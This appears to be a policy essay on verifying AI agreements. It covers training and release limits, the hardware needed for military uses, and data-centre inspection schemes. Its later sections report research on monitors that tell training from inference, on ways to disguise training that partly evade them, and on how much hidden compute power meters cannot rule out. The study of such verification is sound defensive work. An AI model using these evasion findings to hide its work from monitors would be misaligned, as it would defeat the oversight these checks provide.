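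A state that wanted such gains for many tasks at once would need a large data centre, which its rivals could see. But the rivals would have no grounds to object, because a training limit permits inference. They would need a commitment on use to restrain the ability that worried them.

### Releases

Breaking a ban on publishing a model's weights leaves more obvious evidence than breaking any other promise about AI. Developers publish weights so that people will download them, and within hours engineers around the world are running the model and comparing it with others. Without satellites or inspectors, a rival government can also download the model and test whether it has the ability that the agreement meant to contain.

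Publishing a model's weights is also the hardest breach to undo. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fit on a pocket-sized drive. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama models to approved researchers only. About a week later somebody posted the weights online, and Meta never regained control of them. By contrast, a developer that breaks a promise by opening a chatbot to the public can close it again, leaving users with only the answers they saved.

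Seeing a release doesn't always show who is responsible for it. Meta's Llama weights, for example, were leaked against the company's wishes. If that happened under an international agreement, a state might truthfully deny releasing anything, and its rival might reasonably doubt it. A good agreement would say whether states are responsible for leaks and how well they must guard the weights. When an agreement allows release only after tests, outsiders can see the release but not whether the developer did the tests properly.

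Unannounced transfers are much less visible. A government could give a copy of a model to an ally, a contractor or an armed group without leaving a public trace. A thief could take a copy, and the owner might not notice for months or might prefer not to admit it. Governments usually learn about such transfers from intelligence, or by noticing that one system behaves like another.

A release limit also doesn't cover models that developers keep for themselves. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, analysts describe three scenarios for what China might do with a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos. The first is an ordinary release, and the second starts with ministries and trusted companies. In the third, which would fully comply with a release limit, laboratories and ministries keep the model to themselves and the rest of the world hears only rumours.

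A release limit could be a poor safeguard against a rival government, because the army a country fears most may already have access to the model. The limit still keeps dangerous models away from criminals and small states, which is a good reason to have it. But it may encourage a developer that can't sell a model publicly to find government customers, and once a government has the model, only a promise about use would apply.

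### How large the gap is

Public releases are much more visible than AI use. The gap is about as large as it could be, and the trends above are unlikely to close it. A rival can see a published model within hours but may never learn that an army has stopped asking officers to approve strikes. Private transfers and in-house models are almost as hard to see as use.

A government watching a gigawatt site would probably know about it a year or more before anyone could train a model there, and could estimate its power to within about 40%. A use that runs on a few chips in a command post gives no comparable signs. But verifying a training limit requires knowing whether a particular run took place, and outside observation shows little more than the largest run a site could support. I think training limits are currently much easier to verify than promises about use when they are set near the capacity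 of the biggest sites, modestly easier around 10^26 FLOP, and only slightly easier below that, where a site of ordinary size is enough.

The largest sites are getting easier to see, since the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months and public trackers have roughly tripled their coverage in a year. Meanwhile, developers can reach any fixed level of ability at smaller and smaller sites, and increasingly through work that looks like inference. If algorithms keep improving at roughly the estimated rate, the training covered by a limit on a fixed ability could lose most of its visibility in two or three years. Training covered by a limit on the leading developers could stay visible for longer, though they may do more of the work of improving their models in ways that satellites can't distinguish from serving customers.

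Nobody has published the measurements needed to tell how reliable these judgements are. Epoch reports near-perfect estimates in the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, and estimates between 77% and 118% of a reference value in others. But it had adjusted its model using that reference data, so these figures don't show how accurate the model would be for sites outside that data.

A blind test would be better. An independent group could choose a region where it knows every AI data centre, including small ones, and ask analysts to find them using only satellite images and electricity data, not press releases or permits. The test should include warehouses and ordinary data centres, because a method that raises false alarms everywhere would be useless in a dispute between governments. The organisers could then report the share of sites found at 10, 50 and 200 megawatts, and how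 many months after construction began they were found.

A second test could check whether outsiders can tell what a data centre is being used for. A willing operator would train a model in some weeks and serve customers in others, and outside observers would try to tell which was which. If they did no better than chance, verifying a training limit would depend on inside evidence almost as much as verifying a use commitment does. If analysts in the first test found nearly every 10-megawatt site, splitting a training run among small data centres would be a much less effective way to cheat than it now appears.

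## What traces a forbidden use leaves

Anyone can now run a strong AI model on a single server, which draws about 10 kilowatts. Even analysts who could find every 10-megawatt site would therefore miss most of the hardware that a forbidden use needs.

### One server

DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in 2026, is an open-weights model with 1.6 trillion weights. It uses about 49 billion of them to produce each word fragment. vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, gives its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, as 42.7%, or 60% with tools. An army could probably download something stronger, since a newer open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

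The number of chips needed to run the model depends mainly on memory, because they must hold all of its weights, about 890 gigabytes, while it runs. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, so seven chips could just hold the weights, and eight leave room for the text the model is working on. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* gives a tested recipe for eight H200s in one server, and vLLM recommends the same number.

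NVIDIA's *DGX H200* lists the server's maximum power draw as about 10.2 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car uses. The older version with H100 chips has the same maximum. According to NVIDIA, it weighs 130 kilograms and measures 36 by 48 by 90 centimetres, so it would fit under a large desk. It has less memory, so DeepSeek's model would need two of them. The largest AI data centre in operation, at just over 1,000 megawatts, draws as much power as 100,000 of these servers.

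One server is slow if many people share it. NVIDIA tested the model on two kinds of eight-chip system, using long working sessions and requiring at least 50 word fragments a second for each user. One system managed four sessions at a time and the other eight. Their total output was about 170 and 560 fragments a second. At those speeds, writing a thousand-fragment assessment of each of 10,000 proposed targets would take between five and sixteen hours. (A single H200 running at its full rated speed would need about six.)

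Some uses need much more computing power. Nearly 700 AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Running 700 agents at once on DeepSeek's model, at the speeds NVIDIA measured, would take between 90 and 175 servers, or 700 to 1,400 chips. Writing a daily report on each of a billion people would take around 170,000 chips even at the faster speed, and about 200 megawatts, a scale that satellites would easily detect.

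A state could get by with less hardware by using a smaller model or by writing reports only on people whom simpler software had already flagged. DeepSeek's smaller model runs on one chip in a desk-side workstation, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*. The large model can also run on older chips. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running it on the H20, which lacks several advantages of newer chips but is still widely deployed.

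The amount of hardware a forbidden use needs grows with how often a state wants to do it, and has little to do with how dangerous it is. A model can advise a president on a nuclear launch in a minute or two on one server, while reading everybody's messages takes a data centre.

### The American rental threshold

Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, issued a rule to limit this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing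 performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with.

ChinaTalk converts the threshold to roughly 760 H100s, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a figure of about 750. A Chinese company could therefore rent more than 90 servers with eight chips each at one data centre without triggering the rule, and together they would draw nearly a megawatt.

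The threshold is strict by the standards of training. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as fit for training the most advanced models, and notes that the rule also covers large inference deployments. Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between sites, because linked data centres count as one. But BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by renting, and it was not meant to prevent any particular dangerous use.

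A threshold low enough for that would be very hard to administer. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips would fill nearly two million eight-chip servers. BIS expects the rule as written to add about a hundred licence applications a year.

The rule has one exception that depends on purpose. A data centre needs no licence for chips it uses only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or suggest videos. This matters commercially because the operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance and warns that a broad reading of the exception could seriously weaken the rule.

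BIS now also has to check a use commitment, made by companies instead of a rival government. The chips that rank videos in the afternoon could train a model at night, and the exception would then no longer apply. BIS has an advantage over the parties to the Shenzhen understanding because it can refuse to license the operator's next shipment of chips, while neither Washington nor Beijing can threaten to take away hardware that the other's army already owns.

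### One rack in Shanghai

Small amounts of hardware sometimes leave traces. On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai. Exporters need a US licence to ship these chips to China. Bloomberg's reporters learned of the chips from loan documents that the companies had submitted to Chinese regulators, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026).

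Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan, about $14 million, from a local bank and pledged a rack of Nvidia equipment as security. The documents gave the rack's serial number. The reporters entered it in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte would not say who bought it, and nobody has established how it reached China.

The Huang in Stan's title is Alice Huang, founder of the Singapore company Megaspeed, which has ties to the site. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed over suspected chip smuggling. The company denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg found no evidence that it had sent the hardware to the site.

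IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that the rack weighs more than 1,500 kilograms and holds 72 chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once claimed such systems were too big to smuggle. Yet it became public only because its owner needed a loan. The loan documents cover only the equipment that companies pledged to lenders, not the rest of the site, which local media describe as designed for up to 800,000 servers. An army that buys servers from its own budget would leave no such documents.

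The method also needs a serial number. Another company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, listed 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, so the reporters couldn't trace the servers this way. Kezhan had also described a server with Blackwell chips when it borrowed money in late 2025, about a year before anyone outside noticed.

Even a perfect paper trail would show only who owned the chips. Shuoyao's rack has enough chips for nine copies of DeepSeek's model, and the loan documents would be the same whether those copies recommended films or artillery targets. The trail would be more useful under an agreement that required both states to register their chips, because inspectors could then treat any unregistered rack as a violation without asking what it computed. The Shanghai case shows that one serial number can be enough to identify a rack's manufacturer, and a treaty could require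 the manufacturer to name the buyer.

### Six uses compared

Some uses have effects that are far easier to see than the hardware running them. The table compares six uses that governments worry about. Its server counts are rough estimates based on the speeds above.

| Use | Hardware needed | Effects that others can see | Is AI's part visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on nuclear launch | One server | None, unless missiles fly | No |
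| Choice of targets | One or a few servers, plus sensors the army already has | The strikes, how many there are and how fast they come | Rarely, though an unusual pace is a hint |
| Autonomous weapons | A small chip in each weapon | The weapons and what they hit | Sometimes, for example if a drone still finds its target after losing its radio link |
| Hacking | One server for a few agents, about a hundred or more for a swarm | Damage and intruders' tools in the victim's network | Sometimes, from the speed and number of attempts |
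| Propaganda | One server | The posts, though not always the connection between them | Sometimes, but fluent writing proves little |
| Surveillance of a state's own population | Twenty to seventy servers to report daily on a million people, plus cameras and phone records | Cameras, police checks, arrests | Rarely, because the analysis happens inside ministries |

Using AI to advise on nuclear launch is the forbidden use with the highest stakes, and it leaves the least evidence. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The public learned about it only in the 1990s. The United States saw nothing at the time, and it would also have seen nothing if software had made the decision.

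A strike looks the same whether a person or software chose the target, so the best clue for outsiders is the pace of strikes. A sudden rise may suggest that software is producing the target list, but it may also mean that the army has more aircraft, better intelligence or looser rules. The victim can't tell which explanation is right by counting strikes.

Inspectors can at least examine an autonomous weapon, though that may not settle whether it was put to a forbidden use. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Both statements could be true of the same model of drone with different settings. The panel's report did not establish that the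 drones had attacked anyone without a data connection.

AI's part in hacking and propaganda is most visible when the user relies on someone else's service. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that used its models. It could see how the campaigns used the models because the models ran on its servers. An agency running DeepSeek's model on its own server leaves no such record with anyone else. The agency could write 10,000 short posts in under two hours, and they would read much like posts written by people.

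Surveillance of a state's own population has the largest physical presence of any forbidden use, but most of the equipment looks like what ordinary police use. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police used in Xinjiang and found that the system behind it flagged people for behaviour such as using an abnormal amount of electricity. The police needed the app on their phones, which gave researchers something to examine. A foreign visitor on the street could not see later improvements to the software that ranks suspects. The people affected may notice more arrests, but a rival government usually has little at stake and no agreement to enforce.

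The six uses don't all pose the same problem for a treaty. A promise not to damage the power grid works equally well for human and automated attackers. A promise that software will not select targets is different, because the parties care about who made the decision, and a strike does the same damage when an officer selects the targets. Nuclear advice poses the same problem, and it may have no observable effect at all. The Shenzhen understanding concerns those uses.

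### When a person presses the button

Bessent's wording would let an officer approve every recommendation without thinking about it, and at least one account describes an army working roughly that way.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the magazine, officers often spent about twenty seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts must examine each target independently. If the magazine's account is right, a human was involved in each of those strikes.

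An officer who spends twenty seconds on each recommendation can approve 1,440 in an eight-hour shift, but only 48 at ten minutes each. The ratio of strikes to approving officers therefore gives some indication of how much thought each decision could have received. Outsiders can estimate the number of strikes but not the number of officers, and an enemy would have to trust any staffing figure the army published.

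The time a person takes to approve a strike is an imperfect measure of how much they contribute to the decision. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were not careless like the officers in the +972 account, but the system supplied most of what they knew, so their approval added little to its classification. Because they would have been looking at the same screen, ten more minutes might not have helped.

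To contribute judgment, an officer needs information from somewhere other than the software, enough time to use it, and the freedom to refuse without being punished for causing delay. A strike reveals none of these, and an ordinary log shows only how much time the officer had. A careful officer who agrees with the software gives the same order, and causes the same damage, as a careless one who approves its recommendation without checking it.

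An army can measure how well its own officers check the software's recommendations before approving them. During exercises, it could add known errors to the recommendations, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and count how many the officers reject. If they approve nineteen out of twenty planted errors, their involvement is nominal, whatever the regulations require. Airport security services do something similar when they insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans and record whether the screener notices.

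Such a test would teach a government about its own forces, but it would be harder to use as evidence for a rival. Officers who know that errors are coming will look more carefully than they would in a war, and the results describe average behaviour, which gives little reassurance about any single launch. The rejection rate is also a military secret, since an enemy who knew which mistakes the officers miss could try to cause them. The two armies might agree to exchange only a pass or a fail, but each would have to trust the other's scoring.

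### Rewording the promise

Since an outsider can't see judgment, negotiators could write the promise about something an outsider or an inspector can see, as arms control negotiators have done before. The Soviet Union used some of the same airframes for bombers and tankers, so the SALT II treaty of 1979 relied on "functionally related observable differences", visible features that showed what an aircraft could and couldn't do. An aircraft without them counted as a bomber. The treaty never entered into force, but its approach is useful when an important difference is invisible, because the parties can agree to create a visible one.

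Inspectors need visible differences between permitted and forbidden systems more for AI than for aircraft. CNAS notes that a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one, and a missile or car with AI may look the same as one without it. Software is also easier to swap after an inspection than an airframe. Loading DeepSeek's model onto a server takes only fifteen to twenty minutes.

The parties could promise that no missile of a listed type will launch unless two people turn keys to close an electrical circuit that software cannot close. An inspector could examine the switch and the wiring without reading any code. This would rule out a machine launching a missile by itself, which is the worst outcome that the Shenzhen understanding seems meant to prevent. The promise would not cover any AI advice that led the two people to turn their keys. It would also cover only the weapons on the list,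 and would hold only while nobody had wired a bypass, so inspectors would have to return or leave seals behind.

An army could keep its targeting software on computers with no connection to the weapons, so that a person has to type in each set of coordinates. Inspectors could look for cables and radio equipment linking the two. Typing also limits the pace, so at thirty seconds per target, one operator could enter 120 an hour. But the software could still choose all 120, and the operator could enter them without considering any of them. Armies would dislike the delay, and air defence, where seconds matter, would almost certainly need an exemption.

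CNAS suggests restricting physical features such as size, weight, endurance and payload, and leaving each side free to install any software. A state worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could seek a ban on all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. Cold War treaties did the same when they limited whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads.

Limiting drones' endurance may work better than limiting their size. A drone must stay in the air to search for victims, so one that can fly for only ten minutes can't search a wide area, however good its software is. But the limit would still allow autonomous drones that soldiers launch close to their targets. It would also ban long-range drones that a person steers throughout, and the war in Ukraine has made armies much less willing to give up drones of any kind.

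Some rules govern how machines behave. Lamberth and Scharre propose one for how uncrewed ships behave near other vessels, and the parties could add one on the signal an armed machine must give before it fires. Such rules work only for machines that meet the other side in the open, and they don't cover who or what makes the decisions on board. CNAS adds that a software update could change the behaviour quickly, so past good conduct is weak evidence of future conduct.

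The parties could require certain weapons to carry their software in chips that nobody can rewrite. This would prevent updates after an inspection. CNAS prefers it in one respect to monitoring devices that send an alert when software changes, because an alert about a harmless improvement on the eve of a conflict could persuade the other side that the agreement had collapsed. But fixed software would not cover commands that arrive by radio, and the owner could replace the whole chip. It would also prevent the army from correcting mistakes, including the kind that killed the Tornado's crew.

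Each rewording forbids too much, permits too much, or both. A ban on small armed drones also covers weapons that nobody objected to, so states may refuse it. A rule about keys permits conduct that the original promise was meant to exclude, so a state can comply while defeating the promise's purpose. Negotiators can trade one error against the other by adding conditions, but these complicate the rule, and complicated rules tend to do worse in wartime.

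There is also an argument for keeping the purpose in the rule, because CNAS finds that rules for new weapons last longer when they concern what the weapon is intended to do. Nobody can predict the technical details. Its example is the ban on lasers designed to blind. By contrast, in 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and Germany later released gas from canisters. A rule about keys could be bypassed in the same way if armies stopped launching missiles from the kind of control room that has them. An agreement can combine the two approaches by stating the purpose in general terms, so that a clever substitute still counts as a breach, and attaching a list of observable requirements that the parties revise as the technology changes.

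The most workable version of the Shenzhen understanding would probably cover only the weapons that matter most, starting with nuclear missiles, and require a manual step on equipment that no network reaches. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases for years under the New START treaty, so inspecting a switch is at least imaginable, although China has never accepted anything comparable. But the understanding as Bessent described it applies to major military operations of every kind. Most of those begin with an order sent over the same networks that carry everything else, so there is no single switch to inspect. The narrow version would still allow software to plan a conventional campaign, choose its targets and recommend the hour of attack.

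## Whether an inspected data centre can show what its chips were used for

An inspector can check a launch switch by examining one piece of wiring, but inspectors at a data centre would have to account for every hour that thousands of chips worked, without reading what the chips worked on. Researchers have designed ways to do this and have begun to test parts of them.

With these designs, inspectors can most easily tell whether a chip was training a model or running one. It is harder to tell which model ran, and harder still to tell what someone wanted the output for.

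### From sealed chips to pass or fail

Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues propose similar procedures. At a declared site with 10,000 chips, a check would go roughly like this:

1. Inspectors count the chips, compare them with the state's declaration, and seal the enclosures so that nobody can add, remove or rewire a chip unnoticed.
2. Devices that both sides have examined record the traffic between the chips.
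3. The operator logs each job, including the model, the code, the inputs and the outputs, and gives the inspectors a cryptographic hash of the log. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file.
4. Once they have the hashes, the inspectors choose some at random.
5. The operator sends the full logs of the chosen jobs, encrypted, to a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both states build and guard together. Computers there hash the logs again to confirm that nobody has changed them, then repeat the jobs.
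6. The cluster reports only whether each job passed or failed.

The hash commits the operator to an account of each logged job before the operator knows which jobs the inspectors will pick. Even if every entry in the log is accurate, some jobs may be missing. The traffic recordings can help reveal a large missing job, because the chips would still have exchanged data while running it.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the sealed records. One uses "confidential computing", a feature of some leading AI chips that encrypts data so that the machine's owner can't read it and lets the chip sign a statement of what code it is running. The other puts the recorders in the network equipment. This wouldn't require new chips, but many questions about its cost and difficulty remain open. States could use both, so that a flaw in one wouldn't defeat the whole scheme.

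Baker and colleagues' six layers include these two and add four more.

| Layer | What it would contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Needs a chip maker that both sides trust, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network recorders | Traffic to compare with the logs | Researchers still have to work out how to analyse the traffic |
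| Sensors, such as power meters | A check that the logged work adds up to the work done | Probably needs a trusted cluster |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from people who saw a violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| Intelligence agencies | Information gathered without permission | Hard for third parties to confirm |

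The three technical layers would record what the chips did. The other three depend on people, who may also know why.

### Training or inference

In training, a chip runs the model forwards, works backwards through it to find how each weight contributed to the error, and then updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. During the update, the chip spends much of its time moving numbers to and from memory, so its power draw dips briefly.

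In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering training and inference on 17 open-weights models and 25 other conditions, including an idle chip. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data.

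They then made 680 recordings of training that they had tried to disguise as inference in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the others. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in power raised the fourth result to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a developer who escaped detection would need more time or more chips.

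An outside probe needs physical access to each chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, avoided this by using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, memory use and power. In 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, mistaking about 3% of the other work for training. Accuracy fell to 43% on the hardest-to-detect method of disguising training when the classifier had no examples of it. The readings also pass through software the operator controls, so the chips would need tamper-proof reporting.

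Both studies used software that had learned to recognise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested a monitor that learned to recognise the declared work and raised an alarm at anything else. The test covered 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running one small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time.

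This approach requires a trustworthy recording of the declared work. Kimpson found that a flawed recording could make the monitor miss hidden training without raising false alarms, so the monitor would seem to be working. Inspectors would have to watch the recording being made and keep testing the monitor with their own training jobs. A monitor based on recordings from a single session also falsely flagged 29% of the same kind of declared work on other days.

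Kimpson's alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. It also went off for harmless non-AI work and for a training run that discarded every update and so changed no model. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors must investigate but which doesn't prove a violation.

If the monitor's rate of one alarm every 8.8 hours were typical, a site with 10,000 separately monitored chips would have more than 1,100 alarms to investigate every hour. Inspectors could reduce that number by looking only for patterns across many chips, since a large training run uses thousands at once, but they might then miss small jobs.

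Monitoring the whole building's power use would need less equipment. During large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research to track this rhythm as it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a meter taking two readings a second was enough. Over a day, it missed 13% of runs that used the strongest disguise. In small-scale training, that disguise increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

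The site-level results all come from simulations. The two current-probe studies used real hardware, but each used a single H200 NVL, hosted in both cases by Amodo Design. Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with up to eight data-centre chips, far fewer than a site with tens of thousands.

The experiments also mostly used ordinary training and fine-tuning, where the monitored chips update the weights. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips may only produce attempts at tasks, which a smaller cluster learns from. A sensor on one of those chips would correctly report inference. To discover that the site was training a model, inspectors would need logs or traffic recordings showing that the attempts went to the cluster that updates the weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

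### Finding work that nobody logged

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might reveal that the operator left jobs out of the logs. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies, for example with the number format and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this uncertainty allows. Leaving aside overheads such as cooling, and provided the chips have time for the extra work, the limit is

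hidden work ≤ logged work × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

Here r_high is the most energy that each logged operation might have used, r_low is the least, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden operation could use.

As an invented example, suppose the logged work takes up half of a site's capacity, each logged operation used between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and a hidden operation needs at least 0.5 units. The meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 40% of capacity. If inspectors rerun some of the logged jobs under the same conditions and narrow the range to 0.98–1.02 units, that figure falls to 4%.

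Using measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that, in the worst case, power readings alone would not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster number format. They also found a way to hide at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. The worst-case figure fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included rerunning the declared work.

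At the 10,000-chip site, an uncertainty of 5.9% of a month's capacity is about 1.5 × 10^24 operations. Hiding a forbidden training run of 10^26 operations within that margin would take more than five years. The same margin could hide over 700 million 1,000-token answers every month. Inspectors could tolerate this much uncertainty when enforcing a training limit, whereas a single answer might violate a commitment about use.

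### Which model ran

To check an inference job, the trusted cluster reruns it by loading the declared model, giving it the same input and comparing the outputs. But honest reruns often differ. Computers round numbers as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other users the chip is serving. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even a correct computation may therefore fail to match exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times, with the random choice of words switched off, and produced 80 different outputs.

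Karvonen and colleagues' solution is to measure how far an output strays from the expected one. At each step a model scores every possible next word fragment. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. If the operator reveals the seed that generated the random numbers, the inspector can add the same ones and should nearly always pick the same fragment. When the choices differ, the inspector calculates

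gap = (score + random number for the expected fragment) − (score + random number for the claimed fragment)

Rounding errors produce a few small gaps, while a different model or altered settings produce more of them, or larger ones.

The method was tested on three open-weights models, the largest with about 30 billion weights. Each model was run in nine configurations, with around a million word fragments from each. Over 98% of fragments matched. The main test was whether the method could detect that an operator had compressed the model's weights to four bits each to save money. With 300 fragments of output, it scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. It caught the smallest changes when the operator and the inspector had the same hardware, but sometimes missed them when the hardware differed. A trusted cluster might therefore need both Nvidia and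 Huawei chips.

The check also takes little compute. The inspector already has the finished answer and can feed it through the model in one go, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. Checking one job in a thousand from 10,000 chips running at full capacity would take the equivalent of two or three chips, though the cluster doing the checks would need a whole eight-chip server to hold a model the size of DeepSeek's.

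The parties to an agreement could promise to run only approved models on monitored chips, as Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. They could, for example, exclude a model built for choosing targets from civilian data centres, and reruns would show whether each sampled output came from an approved model. They would still have to decide which models were safe to approve, and Scher notes that it is hard to rule out a dangerous ability in a general-purpose model.

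### What the checks give away

In this scheme, the operator hands over the model's weights, the user's text and the random seed, which are what a rival would most like to steal. This is tolerable only if neither side can get data out of the trusted cluster. Researchers have proposed several ways to reveal less, but all have drawbacks.

Confidential computing would let a chip produce a signed statement of what it ran, so the logs might never have to leave the site. But *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that inspectors would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the statement relies on the manufacturer's secret keys and software. China would have to trust Nvidia, an American company, and the United States would have to trust Huawei, a Chinese one.

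A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the model's weights. FlashProve, which *FlashProve-Next* describes as the most efficient known system, takes about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to read the prompt. Such systems also prove the computation of a simplified version of the model, which may give a different answer from the real one, so an honest operator may sometimes be unable to produce a proof.

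Two papers aim to check a model's answers with less computation. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends requests like any other customer and later asks the owner to prove some of the answers. The proof measures how far an answer is from what the claimed model would produce, so nobody needs an exact rerun. The audit reveals nothing about other customers' requests. The method suits a public chatbot better than an army's system, since a rival government can't become one of the army's customers. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes a way for a customer to check an answer without rerunning the model or seeing its internal states.

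The inspectors' instruments can leak secrets too. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical traces to recover the design and weights of models, and to reconstruct users' text from a model's internal routing. A probe that distinguishes training from inference could therefore also be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp's method worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, and the simulated site meter needs only two readings a second. Slower instruments should reveal less, although neither study measured how much.

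An inspector who chooses the test can learn something even from a pass-or-fail answer. A test for artillery coordinates could also look for the name of a particular general. Harack and colleagues discuss this problem as "who watches the watchers?" They hope that both sides could inspect each other's code and test the tests, but accept that this might never work perfectly.

### What the output was for

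In the lorry example, the trusted cluster would rerun the transport ministry's job and the artillery unit's, get the same coordinates, and pass both. A rerun confirms which model and input produced an output, but not who wanted the output or why.

To check what the chips were used for, the parties would have to turn their rule into a test of each job's contents. The test would be a program, probably another AI model, that reads the job's input and output inside the trusted cluster and reports whether the job broke the rule. No inspector would read the text. The parties would still need hashes and reruns, because otherwise the operator could submit harmless text that the chips had never processed.

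Scher proposes using classifiers to detect forbidden AI research in all the prompts, outputs and tool use on monitored chips. AI companies already run similar classifiers on their own services to catch prohibited uses. Scher expects that adding AI research to those prohibited uses would be fairly easy, but that proving to outside inspectors that the classifiers cover everything would be very difficult.

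A joint technical panel would probably have to write the test, since each state would distrust one written by the other. The panel would need experts in the forbidden activity as well as engineers, because it would have to turn every borderline case in the treaty into a line of code or a labelled example. For a ban on designing chemical weapons, chemists could list dangerous compounds and ways to make them. For a ban on software that selects targets, military officers would have to decide before the first inspection whether ranking buildings by military importance counts as selecting targets.

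States would also have to decide whether to keep the test secret. Harack and colleagues recommend that states hide parts of their tests so that operators can't prepare for them. An army would then be running a rival's secret program on its own records. The inspected state might accept this more readily if it could first try the program on invented records whose contents it knew and see whether the answers made sense.

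False alarms would be a practical problem even if every operator were honest. A test that wrongly failed one honest job in a thousand would fail 1,000 in a million. The operator would have to explain those jobs to clear itself, and a convincing explanation might reveal the secrets that the trusted cluster was protecting. Raising the threshold for failing a job would reduce false alarms but let more violations through. Harack and colleagues list the choice between fully automatic checks and human review of ambiguous cases among the political decisions that states would have to make.

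The test would catch purposes that appear in the text, such as when someone asks for a nerve agent recipe or tells the model which regiment the targets are for. It would miss the artillery unit in the lorry example, anything that happened on undeclared hardware, and anything people did or failed to do with an output after it left the data centre, including the human decision that the Shenzhen understanding is about.

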